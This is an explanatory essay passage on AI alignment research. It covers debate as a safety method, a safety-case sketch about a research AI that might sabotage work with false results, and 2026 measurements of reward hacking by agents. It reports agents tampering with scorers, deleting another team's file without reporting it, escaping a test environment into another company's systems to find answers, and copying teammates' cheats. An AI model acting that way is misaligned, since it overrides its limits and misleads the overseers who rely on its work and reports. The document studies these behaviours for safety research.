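Christiano and Amodei wrote *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) with Geoffrey Irving at OpenAI. The paper contains both a theoretical result and an experiment. In the debates it describes, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person decides which made the better case. If one debater makes a false claim, the opponent points to its weakest part, which the debater then has to defend. The opponent then points to the weakest part of that defense, and so on until the person can check what is left.

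In theory, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any problem in the class NP when shown one answer with its supporting evidence. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which contains NP and is believed to be much larger. In the experiment, an image classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time with random pixels and 88.9 per cent when two debating programs chose them.

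Irving later became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. In *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (2025), he and his colleagues Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Benjamin Hilton set out, in four parts, how a company might one day argue that an AI system is safe to use. Their example is an AI system that does research at an AI company and might sabotage the company's work by reporting false results.

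1. Training has made the system good at debate.
2. A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. It does not become much less honest while in use.
4. The company can tolerate some errors.

The third part is continued online training, in which the company keeps running debates on the system's current work and trains it on the outcomes to correct new errors before there are too many. This is the low-stakes argument again. The fourth part is necessary because online training limits the number of errors without preventing any particular one. For example, a bound that allows 2,600 false results in a million rules out sabotage that needs 10,000 of them, but still allows sabotage that needs only one.

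The sketch identifies research that would have to succeed before a company could rely on the argument. For the first part, developers would need a guarantee that training explored enough strategies, because a system might avoid trying the honest ones and never learn them. The second part faces a problem that Christiano and Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can make an argument so long that it must contain a mistake, but neither debater can find it.

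In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a new form of debate that deals with this problem under some conditions. One system breaks a claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. An honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, as long as small changes in the estimates for the parts do not greatly change the answer to the main question.

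The institute also began to fund such work elsewhere. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million and invited proposals from fields including learning theory and complexity theory. In this programme, theorems are one part of a larger argument that also includes experiments and limits on how a company uses the system. Taylor and colleagues had hoped that a theorem alone would cover the learner's mistakes.

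### Measuring reward hacking in 2026

Reward hacking still goes by the name used in the Google Brain paper, but testers now study it in agents that do office and programming work. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. Its reward hacking test covered 20 models and measured the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

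Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs every variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the program that scores it, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

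Further figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the tests.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
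| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The best of these models clearly succeed by the standard of DeepMind's 2018 agenda, because they cheat far less than others available at the same time, but they would all fail Christiano's 2016 standard. A system that answered 100,000 questions a day and cheated on 0.8 per cent of them would give about 800 bad answers a day, and practically no day would be free of them. Ordinary work may offer fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios do, but the rate would have to be more than a thousand times lower for most days to be free of cheating.

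Even rare cheating can be serious. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. An average over scenarios counts such a run the same as one in which an agent edits a scoring file.

A tester also has to recognise cheating to count it, and both people and AI judges miss some of it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) therefore added shortcuts to an existing set of programming tasks so that a program can detect whether an agent has used one. The hidden scores in AI Safety Gridworlds served a similar purpose in much simpler worlds. Efroni also varied how much the instructions revealed about the shortcuts, to test whether a warning can prevent cheating that its writer did not foresee. The method detects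 only the use of the added shortcuts, so it can miss an agent that cheats in another way.

All these tests rely on the measured rate holding when people use the agents, but Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that working alongside other agents can change it greatly. He ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When agents were told that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, although similar agents rarely cheated when working alone.

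When the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of the agents still cheated. Cheating also carried over to new problems. When agents were given a different problem and an empty record, 70 per cent of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had earlier seen an empty record.

In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. This is a form of distributional shift that the agents produce themselves, because each agent's work becomes part of the next one's input. A developer who tests agents one at a time could therefore measure a much lower rate of cheating than occurs when the same agents work together.
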